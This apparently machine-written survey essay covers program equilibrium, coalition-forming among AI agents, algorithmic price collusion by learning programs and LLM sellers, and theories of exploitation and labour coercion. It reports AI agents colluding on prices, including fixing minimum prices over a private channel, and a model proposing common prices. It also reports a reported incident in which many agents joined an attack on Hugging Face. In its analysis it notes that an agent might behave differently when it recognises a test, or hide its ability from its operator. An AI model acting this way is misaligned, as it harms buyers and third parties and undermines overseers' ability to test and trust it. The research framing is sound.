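In Tennenholtz's model, agents A and B each submit a program that can read the other's program before it acts. If both submit a program that shares only when the other program is identical to it, both share and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program refuses to share and A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither can gain by changing programs, and the pair is called a program equilibrium. Unlike the Maghribi traders, the agents can cooperate this way without expecting to do business again.

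*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program in Tennenholtz's paper to earlier work, published in 1984 and 1988. Readable code does not make cooperation certain. Duclaux and colleagues prove that two programs that always refuse to cooperate are also in equilibrium, because neither side gains by being the only one to change.

### Unequal bargains

The same device can enforce an unfair deal. Both programs must have the same text, but that text can give the two players different instructions. Suppose B must always share and A must share only half the time. A then gets 3 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 4. B averages 1.5, half of 3. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then refuses to share. Both averages are higher than that, so neither player will deviate.

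More generally, if A shares with probability *p*, the two receive

5 − 2*p* and 3*p*.

B accepts as long as 3*p* is at least 1, so A could lower *p* to a third and take about 4.33, leaving B with 1. Unequal deals also reduce the total, from 6 under equal sharing to 5.5 under the (4, 1.5) deal and about 5.33 under the most unequal one. Tennenholtz proves more generally that, for any number of players, such programs can support any outcome the players can reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others can't prevent it from getting.

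The theory doesn't determine who will get the 4. If A can publish its program first and credibly refuse to change it, B has to choose between 1.5 and 1. Hadfield and Koh describe a related advantage in delegated bargaining, where a principal can gain by choosing an agent that is less desperate to reach a deal. But both sides may do this. If A's agent won't accept less than 70 of the 100 and the agent for B and C won't accept less than 50, nobody gets anything.

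### What code can do for a coalition

Readable programs could stop A from bribing B or C. Each could run a program that refuses to work for less than 25 as long as the other runs the same program, and otherwise offers to work for 1. If B switches programs to take A's 30, C's program detects the change and undercuts B. B can expect to lose the job, so it has no reason to take the bribe. But this works only if A can't sign a contract with B before C reacts.

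Committing through code helps less when any two of the three agents can earn 100 together. Three identical programs could enforce a split of about 33 each against any single deviator. But a program equilibrium only guarantees that no agent gains by changing its program alone, so two agents could change theirs together and get 50 each. Their new programs might then bind them to each other, which would shut the third agent out for good and end the bidding.

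People have long made conditional commitments too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, which bind each side only if the other signs, and of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. Such a promise can keep prices at the monopoly level even though it sounds good for customers, because a rival gains no customers by cutting its price. As in any cartel, the sellers gain at the expense of people outside the agreement.

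### Three objections

The simplest objection is that requiring identical programs is too strict. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), even an added comment that doesn't affect how a program runs would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that programs may differ simply because different communities of programmers wrote them. A coalition that relied on identical programs would exclude outsiders who were willing to cooperate.

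A party can also show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but behaves differently, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither had read the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, both therefore refuse to cooperate. Tennenholtz assumes that a shared computer reads and runs both programs. In practice, a third party would have to run the programs or certify which ones are running, and the agents would have to trust it.

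The third difficulty is that today's AI agents run on neural networks, not short programs. Cooper and colleagues think it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large network's output.

### Programs that look for proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced exact code matching with proof. The basic idea is that a program cooperates only after finding a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. The paper's programs can cooperate with partners whose code is different, and they never cooperate with a partner that defects.

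Two programs that each cooperate only if they can prove the other will cooperate do both cooperate if they search far enough for a proof, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs will cooperate would cause them both to cooperate, so such a proof exists for them to find.

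Such programs can be surprisingly hard to predict. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found designs that seem likely to defect against each other but cooperate, and others that do the reverse. They also listed ten open problems, one of which Duclaux and colleagues solved. They showed that a program that defects unless it can prove its partner will cooperate always exploits one that cooperates unless it can prove its partner will defect.

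Duclaux and colleagues also had a computer check their proofs, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by Claude models. That makes the theory more reliable, but it is still far from practical use. Some of the match-ups depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. The programs' search for proofs would also take far too much computing to run, so the researchers prove what it would find.

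### Programs that run each other

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. If programs A and B both do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with a simple program. With a small probability, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would play against it, and copies that move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

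If the small probability is 5 per cent, two such programs average 19 nested runs before one of them cooperates without first running the other. The rest then copy it, and both sides get 3. A program that always defects against one of them gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2.

This doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program now has to run two others, each of which runs two more, so the number of runs can grow very quickly. And if A runs B and sees it defect, A can't tell whom to punish, because B may be cheating or may be punishing C for cheating. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many layers of simulation there will be, and each layer gets a shorter version of it. Simulation can then support nearly everything that exact matching can, and they prove that some outcomes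 can't be achieved without the shared list.

Simulation suits neural networks better than proof does, because one can run a model without understanding it. But the other party has to provide a copy of its model or let somebody run it. The model must also be unable to tell that it is being simulated, because a model that recognises a test can cooperate in the test and defect in the real interaction.

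### Agents as readers

A language model can also read the other program and judge what it will do. Earlier attempts at automatic analysis went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. The top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. With comments and revealing names removed, the best model was right 88 per cent of the time. Current models would probably do better.

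Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing each new version, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. The programs used the opponent's code most at the start and later relied on the record of past moves. The researchers also simulated what would happen if the more successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, in which players collect coins, agents that simply maximised their own score displaced both types.

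These experiments suggest a way around the neural network problem. An agent can write a short program to act for it, so its partner needs to read only that program. If neither side can change the program afterwards, this also prevents a swap. But the program can control only what it has access to, so it can release a payment on time but can't make the agent do careful work.

### Groups that know only part of the code

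Agents may be able to cooperate without complete information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight simple programs that received imperfect information about which program they were facing. When programs had to be 80 per cent sure that a partner was suitable before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required complete certainty needed full information to cooperate.

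The exact numbers matter little, since they come from eight toy programs. But if real agents behave similarly, a small increase in the information they have about each other could suddenly make a coalition possible. Copies of one model already have a lot of this information, so they may cooperate more easily with each other than with agents built on another model, even when their principals' interests conflict.

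Most of this work involves only two players, and coalitions get harder with more players. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) ran 2,400 trials with agents on three language models and found that a prompting method made the groups significantly more stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports figures for a method of the same name, in which agents think a few steps ahead before deciding whether to stay. In tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents, 73.2 per cent of the arrangements were stable, compared with 58.4 per cent when the agents used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These figures are generous, because the tests counted an arrangement as stable if no single agent wanted to move, and didn't check whether several agents could do better by leaving together.

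### Whether the weak or the strong gain more

Glass's own experiment gives the weak some reason for hope. In his game, one player chooses whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all, and the other has no say. Each of the nine strategies is a short text that the other players can read, and a language model works out how each would treat the others. Strategies that shared with cooperative players and kept everything when paired with selfish ones generally did best.

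One strategy protects defenceless players by punishing those who exploit them. It treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Glass assumes that money matters less the more a player has, so taking a second 30 units adds only about a fifth as much satisfaction as receiving the first 30. One player using this strategy can therefore cancel out the gain from exploiting up to five defenceless players. If every unit counted equally, one protector would cancel out the gain from exploiting only one.

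Each strategy has the power to decide as often as it is subject to another's decision. An agent that never has that power can't reward or punish anyone, so it has to rely on protectors that can.

In the game where A owns the only computer, A already gets 100, so a coalition could only improve things for B and C. Olson's argument similarly implies that making it easier to organise changes more for a million customers of computing power, who could not organise before, than for the few owners, who always could.

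Whether B and C benefit from a pact depends mainly on whether A can replace them. If they are independent agents with ordinary skills, A can rent a third copy of the same model, and their pact is worthless. If they are delegates for households that buy from the only broadband company in town, the company can't replace its customers with copies. A pact among those households could be worth a lot, provided that the company can't prevent it by making separate deals with them before they commit.

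The strong can use the same tools. Readable code can remove the mutual distrust that keeps large parties from ganging up on a smaller one, and whoever commits first can demand the 4 and leave the other side 1.5. If A also owns the machines that run B and C's programs, it can refuse to run any program that binds them to each other. So as coalitions become easier to form, the weak will probably gain more than the strong if they are people or own something nobody can copy, and can also make their commitments on machines the strong don't control. Otherwise, the strong will probably gain more.

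## Collusion among pricing algorithms and AI agents

A cartel is a coalition of sellers who limit competition among themselves, usually by agreeing on a price or dividing up the market. Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is mostly legal because competition law generally punishes agreements rather than high prices.

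Economists know more about cartels than about other coalitions. They have records of hundreds of human cartels, and since 2020 they have run many experiments in which software sets prices.

### How long human cartels lasted

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of cartels from the nineteenth century onwards. The cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

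Stigler argued in 1964 that cheating was the main threat to a cartel, because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating sometimes ended cartels, but new competitors and quarrels over how to adjust the agreement ended more.

Their later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average and had about seven members. Almost 80 per cent ended when the authorities stepped in, and only six ended mainly because of cheating. The vitamin B6 cartel gave up because new Chinese competitors raised their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993.

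The legal and economic causes are hard to separate. In 2005 Shell reported a wax cartel to the European Commission in return for leniency, a month after the cartel's members failed to agree on prices. The sample also contains only cartels that got caught, and very short ones rarely attract attention, so 8.1 years is probably too high for cartels in general.

Cartels that compensated members who sold less than their quota were less likely to break up, and those that punished cheats were more likely to. This suggests that successful cartels depend more on good records and negotiation than on price wars. It doesn't prove that punishment is harmful, since a cartel in trouble has more cheats to punish.

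### Why faster pricing could help a cartel

Suppose *n* sellers of the same product all charge the monopoly price and share the total profit, *M*, equally. A seller who undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market and earns *M* for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no seller makes a profit again.

Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. A seller who never cheats earns *M*/*n* in every period, which is worth

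(*M*/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = *M* / (*n*(1 − δ)).

Cheating doesn't pay if this is at least *M*, which means that

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and ten need at least 0.9. The discount factor depends on the interest rate and on the time between price changes. At 5 per cent annual interest, the largest number of sellers who could sustain the monopoly price is:

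| Sellers change prices | Discount factor | Largest number of sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.952 | 21 |
| Once a month | 0.996 | 246 |
| Once a day | 0.99987 | About 7,500 |

Faster pricing helps sustain collusion because a cheat has only a day to profit before the others respond, instead of a year. Software can change prices every minute, which would raise the limit to more than ten million sellers. Sellers who could read one another's pricing programs, as in a program equilibrium, might be able to respond to cheating without delay.

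No real cartel comes close to these numbers, because the condition leaves out most of what makes collusion difficult:

- It assumes that everyone sees a price cut at once. If a secret discount stays hidden for a year, the limit falls back to 21 sellers, however often they change their public prices.
- The market has to continue. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that it ends or that a seller replaces its software with something incompatible, the limit is 98.
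- Customers have to buy a little every day. A cheat who wins a year-long contract keeps a year's profit.
- The sellers must have the same costs and products, or they may disagree about which price to charge.
- They must be willing to fight a price war that hurts them too.
- No new seller can enter the market, and no authority can fine the existing ones.

The condition also doesn't explain how sellers reach the high price. When it holds, the high price could last once they got there, but the competitive price would last too.

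### A measure of collusion

Most of the experiments with pricing software use a simulated market that the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors adopted in a 2020 paper. Two sellers each make a product for $1. The products differ slightly, so a seller can charge a little more than its rival and keep some customers. If each seller maximises its own profit for the current round, both charge about $1.47 and earn 22.29 each. If one company owned both, it would charge $1.92 and earn 33.75 from each product.

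The collusion index compares actual profit with these two benchmarks:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A seller that earns 27.19, for example, has an index of (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43. Zero means full competition, and 1 means the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist would.

A high price doesn't always give a high index. If both sellers charged $2.31, the price would be 57 per cent higher than under competition, but so many customers would buy nothing that each seller would earn only about 23.9, giving an index of 0.14.

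### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano's sellers were programs that used a simple method called Q-learning. Each program kept a table of how well each price had worked after each combination of prices in the previous round. It usually picked the price with the best record but sometimes tried one at random, less and less often over time. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they could not communicate and nobody told them to collude. When one cut its price, the other responded with cuts that shrank over several rounds.

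But they learned very slowly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained similar programs until their preferred prices stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. At one round a day, that would take 274 years.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. The economist Stephanie Assad and her co-authors could not observe which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Margins rose only where all the local competitors seemed to have adopted the software. Stations without nearby competitors saw no increase, which suggests that the software weakened competition instead of just helping owners choose better prices. But the study could not show how the programs arrived at their prices.

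In 2023, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin studied learning programs that bought and sold stored electricity, and found that apparent collusion could come from too little exploration. A program that happens to do badly with a low price early on, while its rival is still choosing prices at random, may rarely try that price again. Both programs can then get stuck at high prices even though either would gain from a cut. In Keppo and colleagues' version, the chance of trying a random price falls below 2 per cent within 1,000 rounds.

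The usual reply is that Calvano's programs punished price cuts, which programs that were merely stuck at high prices would not be expected to do. This is good evidence that those programs had learned to retaliate, but not that every program charging high prices has. Buyers overpay in either case, but the remedy may differ, because more exploration could lead a stuck program to lower its prices but might not stop one that has learned to retaliate.

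### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without 274 years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent received the prices and its own results from the last 100 rounds, and could write notes to use in its next decision. The agents were not told how demand worked or that their competitor was a computer.

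The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different prices. The first set added that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually means more units sold. Across 21 runs with each, both sets produced prices above the competitive level, but the first set led to much higher prices, and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

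A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without thinking of a cartel. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, its answer was no. Several shopkeepers could therefore act in good faith and still end up with collusive prices.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.2 with the instruction that had produced the higher prices. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, which gives the index of 0.43 worked out above. The tendency has survived two years of progress, as they argue, but it seems weaker than in GPT-4, which earned an average profit of 28.62 (an index of 0.55) even with the instruction that led to lower prices.

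*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and confirmed only part of the result. The first instruction again led to higher prices than the second. Under the first, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price was below the competitive level. The effect of wording therefore seems fairly robust, but whether agents collude under both instructions depends on the model.

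### Whether fear of a price war explains the prices

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. They went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 4 cents more on average. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. This shows that the agents' written reasoning affects what they do, although erasing their other notes may also have had some effect.

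The agents did retaliate, but only mildly. With the instruction that led to higher prices, a seller responded to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price by about 1 cent in the next round. If the cut lasted, the response would grow to about 2 cents. Starting from $1.80, the seller that made the cut would then earn about 6 per cent more than before, according to the market's demand formula. Retaliation this weak would not deter a seller who understood it. (The average may hide a few much harsher responses.)

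The agents probably kept prices high partly because they expected a worse price war than would have happened. They may have learned to expect this from business writing, which often warns against price wars. The instruction that encouraged bolder experiments led to lower prices, which also lends some support to Abada and Lambin's objection. When the researchers questioned them, the more cautious agents showed they knew that a lower price would sell more, so ignorance of demand doesn't explain the high prices.

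If caution is the main cause, competition between owners could gradually reduce it. When Fish and colleagues gave each of the two sellers a different instruction, the one with the bolder instruction charged less and earned more. Owners who copied whichever seller earned more would gradually switch to the bolder instruction, even though they would all earn less once everyone had switched.

### More sellers and different sellers

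Keppo and colleagues tested how well collusion survives when the market has more sellers. Their agents ran on a DeepSeek model and had instructions to value profit in the next round at 95 per cent of profit now. With that discount factor, the simple condition would allow 20 sellers. The researchers compared every result with $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers should bring this price down, however, so the last two columns below use the competitive price for each number of identical sellers:

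| Sellers | Average price | Reported increase over $1.47 | Competitive price for this many sellers | Increase over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22 per cent | $1.47 | 22 per cent |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36 per cent | $1.37 | 46 per cent |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11 per cent | $1.33 | 23 per cent |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3 per cent | $1.31 | 15 per cent |

The three sellers charged $2.00, exactly what one owner of all three products would charge, though agents might also choose $2.00 because it is a round number. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed. But the five sellers' prices were about 15 per cent higher than competition among five sellers would produce. Adding sellers seems to weaken collusion, but less than the reported figures suggest.

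Differences between the sellers also affected prices. When one of two agents had instructions to care only about the current round, prices were 10 per cent above the competitive level instead of 22. When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, they were 7 per cent above. An agent paired with a Q-learning program never settled on a stable high price, because the program didn't respond to the agent's attempts to keep prices steady. This may help explain why margins at German petrol stations rose only where all the competitors had adopted the software. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's price.

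OpenAI's GPT-5-mini behaved more erratically. Two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, more than a competent cartel would charge, so buyers paid far too much while sellers gained little. When the researchers told the agents to avoid collusion, the price fell to about $1.04, below the competitive level. A single instruction can therefore prevent collusion, but a seller has little reason to give that instruction, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

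Garra found that warnings to the agents lowered prices, but not all the way to the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages, which rise with the amount buyers overpay, brought prices close to that level.

### What happens when agents can talk

None of these agents could exchange messages. Anthropic let agents do so in some of the market experiments it reported in August 2026. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost them 10 each, and each agent tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would hurt them all and offered to discuss who would serve which customers. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices.

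The agents thus solved the problem of choosing a price, which the repeated-pricing condition does not determine. Like successful human cartels, they also had a way to settle later disagreements. An apparently private channel could also help the authorities if they can read it, because an explicit agreement is much easier to prosecute than a pattern of prices.

Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public list. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but the evidence is weaker. Competing sellers of identical goods also end up with the same price, and it's unclear from the account how far above 10 the prices were. If the agents were copies of one model, they may also have chosen the same number because they reason alike. Reasoning alike can also hurt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the company's agents all stopped cooperating at the same moment,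 and all lost as a result.

Agents can also divide a market without fixing a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and began to leave some goods to their competitors. International cartels often divide markets by country in a similar way, since a seller can easily notice a rival in its own territory.

Training probably affects how readily agents form cartels. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Andon Labs reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced such conduct to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Greater ability therefore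 does not inevitably lead to collusion. But the training may have made the agents better at business, which would give an owner who wants profit a reason to keep it.

### When some agents don't join

About 500 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident did not join the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson reports that agents that joined gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under other agents had made them more willing to go along. These motives differ from those of a cartel member, who joins for a share of the profit.

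The agents that took part may not have been typical. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to come across the group unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task. There is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report the others. Human cartels, by contrast, often end when one member confesses to escape a fine. An authority could offer the same deal to the owners of pricing agents, provided the owners know what their agents are doing.

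The attack could go ahead without the other 500 agents. A price cartel could not easily ignore so many outsiders, because they could undercut it and take its customers, as the Chinese vitamin producers did. AI agents may make such undercutting more likely, since anyone who can rent computing power can copy a capable seller and enter the market. When Garra added a seller that set its prices at random, prices fell further than they did with a warning or expected damages.

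A newcomer that runs on the same model as the existing sellers may behave differently from a randomly chosen one. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a third agent joined the other two at an even higher price. Existing sellers can also try to keep newcomers out. In Levenstein and Suslow's later sample, 36 per cent of cartels did this, for example by refusing to license technology. If a cartel's members owned most of the computing power, they could refuse to rent it to anyone who might undercut them.

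## What exploitation is and when it pays the stronger party

A cartel that owned most of the world's computing power could charge a small firm nearly everything the firm earned by using that power. The firm would still pay, since it would earn nothing otherwise. People would disagree about whether this is exploitation or just a high price.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. A chess player who exploits an opponent's weak defence does nothing wrong, so the difficulty is saying what makes an advantage unfair.

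### Three definitions

The economists Arthur Pigou and Joan Robinson held that an employer exploits a worker by paying her less than she adds to the firm's output. If hiring her brings a bakery an extra $10 an hour after the cost of flour, and it pays her $3, it exploits her. This test rules out exploitation in a perfectly competitive market, because other bakeries would bid her wage up to $10. The test also covers land and machines, so a bakery that rented an oven for less than it adds to output would be exploiting the oven's owner.

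The economist John Roemer defined exploitation in terms of who owns what. In his 1982 test, a group hypothetically leaves society with an equal share, per person, of everything people can own. The others exploit the group if its leaving would make the group better off and the others worse off, and if the others also dominate the group. He later added that the others must profit from the group, meaning that they would be worse off if they left with what they own now. For feudal serfs, he let the group leave with only what it already had. Serfs would have gained even then, assuming that the lord's protection was worth little to them.

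The philosopher Alan Wertheimer judged whether a transaction was exploitative by comparing its price with the one a competitive market would produce if neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or distress. By this standard, a man who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water exploits her, although the water saves her life and both of them gain. The unfairness can't come from his taking too large a share of the gain, because she gets 99.9 per cent of it if she values her life at $1 million.

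The three tests give different answers in some cases. In the table, a few people own all the bakeries:

| Case | Pay below what the worker adds | Roemer | Wertheimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only bakery in town pays $3 to a worker who adds $10 | Exploitation | Exploitation | Exploitation |
| Many bakeries compete, but so many people want work that one more adds only $3, and the pay is $3 | No | Exploitation | No |
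| The hiker pays $1,000 for water | Does not apply | Hard to apply | Exploitation |
| A rich village and a poor one never deal with each other | No | No | No |

Each test has problems. Under the pay test, a worker's fair wage can rise because a colleague quit, since each extra baker adds a little less than the one before. Critics of Roemer say people can exploit each other even where nobody got their property unjustly, and that his domination condition is ad hoc. Wertheimer wants to exclude pressure, but someone who forgot her lunch and pays extra for a sandwich hasn't obviously been wronged.

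The crowded labour market in the second row matters most here, because an economy of copied agents might look a lot like it.

### Inequality, theft and coercion

Small changes to the desert story turn exploitation into something else. If the man takes the hiker's wallet while she sleeps, that is theft, because she never agreed to anything and is worse off than if they had never met. If he punctures her canteen and then offers to sell her water, he is coercing her, because he gets her agreement by making her outside option worse. If he is rich, she is poor and they never meet, there is inequality but no exploitation.

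Coercion is often a means of exploiting someone, but a seller who finds the hiker already thirsty can exploit her without it. The distinction matters because stopping people from puncturing canteens would clearly help her, while forbidding the man to charge $1,000 helps only if he would then sell the water for less instead of walking on.

### A bargain over 100

Suppose two parties can make 100 together. Without a deal, the stronger would get 40 and the weaker 10, so the surplus from a deal is 50. If they split the surplus equally, the stronger gets 40 + 25 = 65 and the weaker gets 10 + 25 = 35.

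Now suppose the stronger party can spend 2 to cut the weaker one's outside option from 10 to 0. The surplus rises to 60, and splitting it equally gives the stronger party 70 and the weaker one 30. Subtracting the 2 it spent, the stronger party has 68. It has gained 3 and the weaker one has lost 5. The difference is the 2 that the stronger party spent, which produced nothing.

If the outside options are *s* for the stronger party and *w* for the weaker, the stronger gets

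50 + (*s* − *w*)/2.

So the stronger party gains half of any reduction in *w*. Cutting *w* by 10 gains it 5, and coercion is profitable if it costs less than 5. By the same formula, if a rival were about to raise *w* from 10 to 30, the stronger party would pay up to 10 to keep the rival out.

How much the stronger party gains by cutting *w* to 0 depends on how the two bargain. If the stronger party can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers just over 10 and keeps nearly 90, so the cut gains it the full 10. But if each side can use its outside option only by ending the talks for good, as in one version of the hold-up example, each gets 50 because neither option is worth more than that, and cutting *w* to 0 gains the stronger party nothing.

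An independent AI agent could be very easy to coerce. If it has learned a business on one company's machines, the company can lower the agent's outside option just by refusing to hand over the agent's memory.

Whether the original split of 65 and 35 was already exploitation depends partly on why the weaker party had only 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tourist who must sell her phone immediately because a burglar emptied her hotel room. With more time she could get up to $1,000 for it, but the only buyer around will pay at most $200. The price is reasonable under a formula that starts from her desperation, but she accepts it only because of the burglary. The philosopher Hillel Steiner includes such a prior injustice in his definition of exploitation.

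### Free land and unfree farmers

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) notes that for most of history, most labour transactions depended on force or the threat of it. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) offers an influential explanation, starting from Russia, where peasants were free before about 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, the state fought long wars and paid many of its soldiers in land, which peasants were supposed to farm for them. But conquests had opened up better soil along the Volga, and many peasants left for it. The soldiers had plenty of land but too few people to work it, so the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

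Suppose a family can grow 20 sacks of grain a year on free land and needs 8 to live. A landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer 20 sacks, so he earns nothing. If the law forbids the family to leave, he can let it keep 8 and take 12. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, and most farms there were about the size that one family could work.

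Now suppose the population grows until one more family adds only 9 sacks. A free family will work for 9, so binding it saves the landowner only one sack, which may not pay for a guard. But land is now valuable, so if the families on his estate grow an average of 14 sacks each, he can pay them 9 and keep 5 from each without forcing anyone. In Domar's account, people in this situation become free but stay poor.

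He also doubted that slavery ends just because free people work better. If a free worker would produce 5 more sacks than a slave but cost 8 more sacks in wages, the owner keeps the slave, even though the country would be richer if he freed him.

Scarce labour gives landowners a motive to coerce workers, but they also need the government's help, and Domar acknowledged that his model doesn't explain when they get it. He also noted that serfdom did not come back in England after 1348, even though the Black Death had made labour scarce. He considered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but the data he found didn't support this. Advantage (2018), a University of Warwick magazine, reports that scholars debated the hypothesis for a long time and largely dismissed it. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* rebuilds it as a formal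 model in which the outcome also depends on the technology of production and on who owns the land to begin with.

### Why a better outside option means less force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer a way to reconcile the English and Russian cases. They treat coercion as anything an employer does to lower a worker's outside option. They call it "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor the employer.

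In their model, an employer decides how much to spend on guns and offers a contract. A worker who refuses gets her outside option minus the punishment the guns make possible. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes success more likely. The employer sees only whether the job succeeded. He can reward success and punish failure, but he can't fine her, because she has no money.

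An employer with guns can pay a worker less for success. Suppose guns lower the wage he must pay when she succeeds by $10. This saves him $9 on average if she succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but only $5 if she succeeds half the time. If the guns cost $7, he will use them only in the first case. Force and effort therefore rise together, so a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, who wants more effort from her and uses more force to get it. Coercion also always lowers their combined welfare, because it is a wasteful way of moving money from her to him.

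A better outside option helps the worker in two ways. The employer has to offer her more, and because her effort now costs him more, he settles for less effort and spends less on guns. If her outside option improves by $10, she gains more than $10, whereas the weaker party in the bargain over 100 gained only half of any such improvement.

A shortage of workers can therefore make force more profitable, because it raises the price of what they produce, or less profitable, because it raises the wages they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that after the Black Death the second effect was stronger in Western Europe, where a runaway serf might find work in a town. In Eastern Europe, serfdom grew as the population fell. Towns there were fewer and weaker, and landowners could sell their crops to the West at good prices.

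These results depend on the employer being unable to dictate effort. If he could, he would use the same amount of force whatever the worker's outside option was. Either case might apply to AI agents, because an operator can decide how much computing power an agent uses, which is a bit like dictating effort, but can't always tell whether the agent is holding back. If an independent agent can hold back, being able to move to another provider should protect it from coercion, as it protected serfs near towns. If it can't, being able to move would still improve its terms but wouldn't reduce its operator's reason to use force.

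In the model, coerced workers gain from learning skills they could use elsewhere, but learning skills useful only to their present employer leads him to use more force against them. They may even have a reason to damage his equipment. An independent AI agent in the same position would have a reason to hide how good it was at its job.

### The wages of copied workers

Russian landowners competed for peasants because they had no way to increase the supply quickly. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson worked out what would happen to wages if workers could be copied quickly. The book is about computer emulations of human brains, but its argument applies to any worker that can be copied.

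Suppose an agent earns $20 an hour and a copy costs $2 an hour to run. Anyone who adds a copy gains $18 an hour, so the number of copies grows until the wage falls to about $2. That wage just covers the agent's computing power, which for an agent is bare subsistence. It hardly matters if most agents or their owners refuse to allow copying, because one willing agent can supply the whole market.

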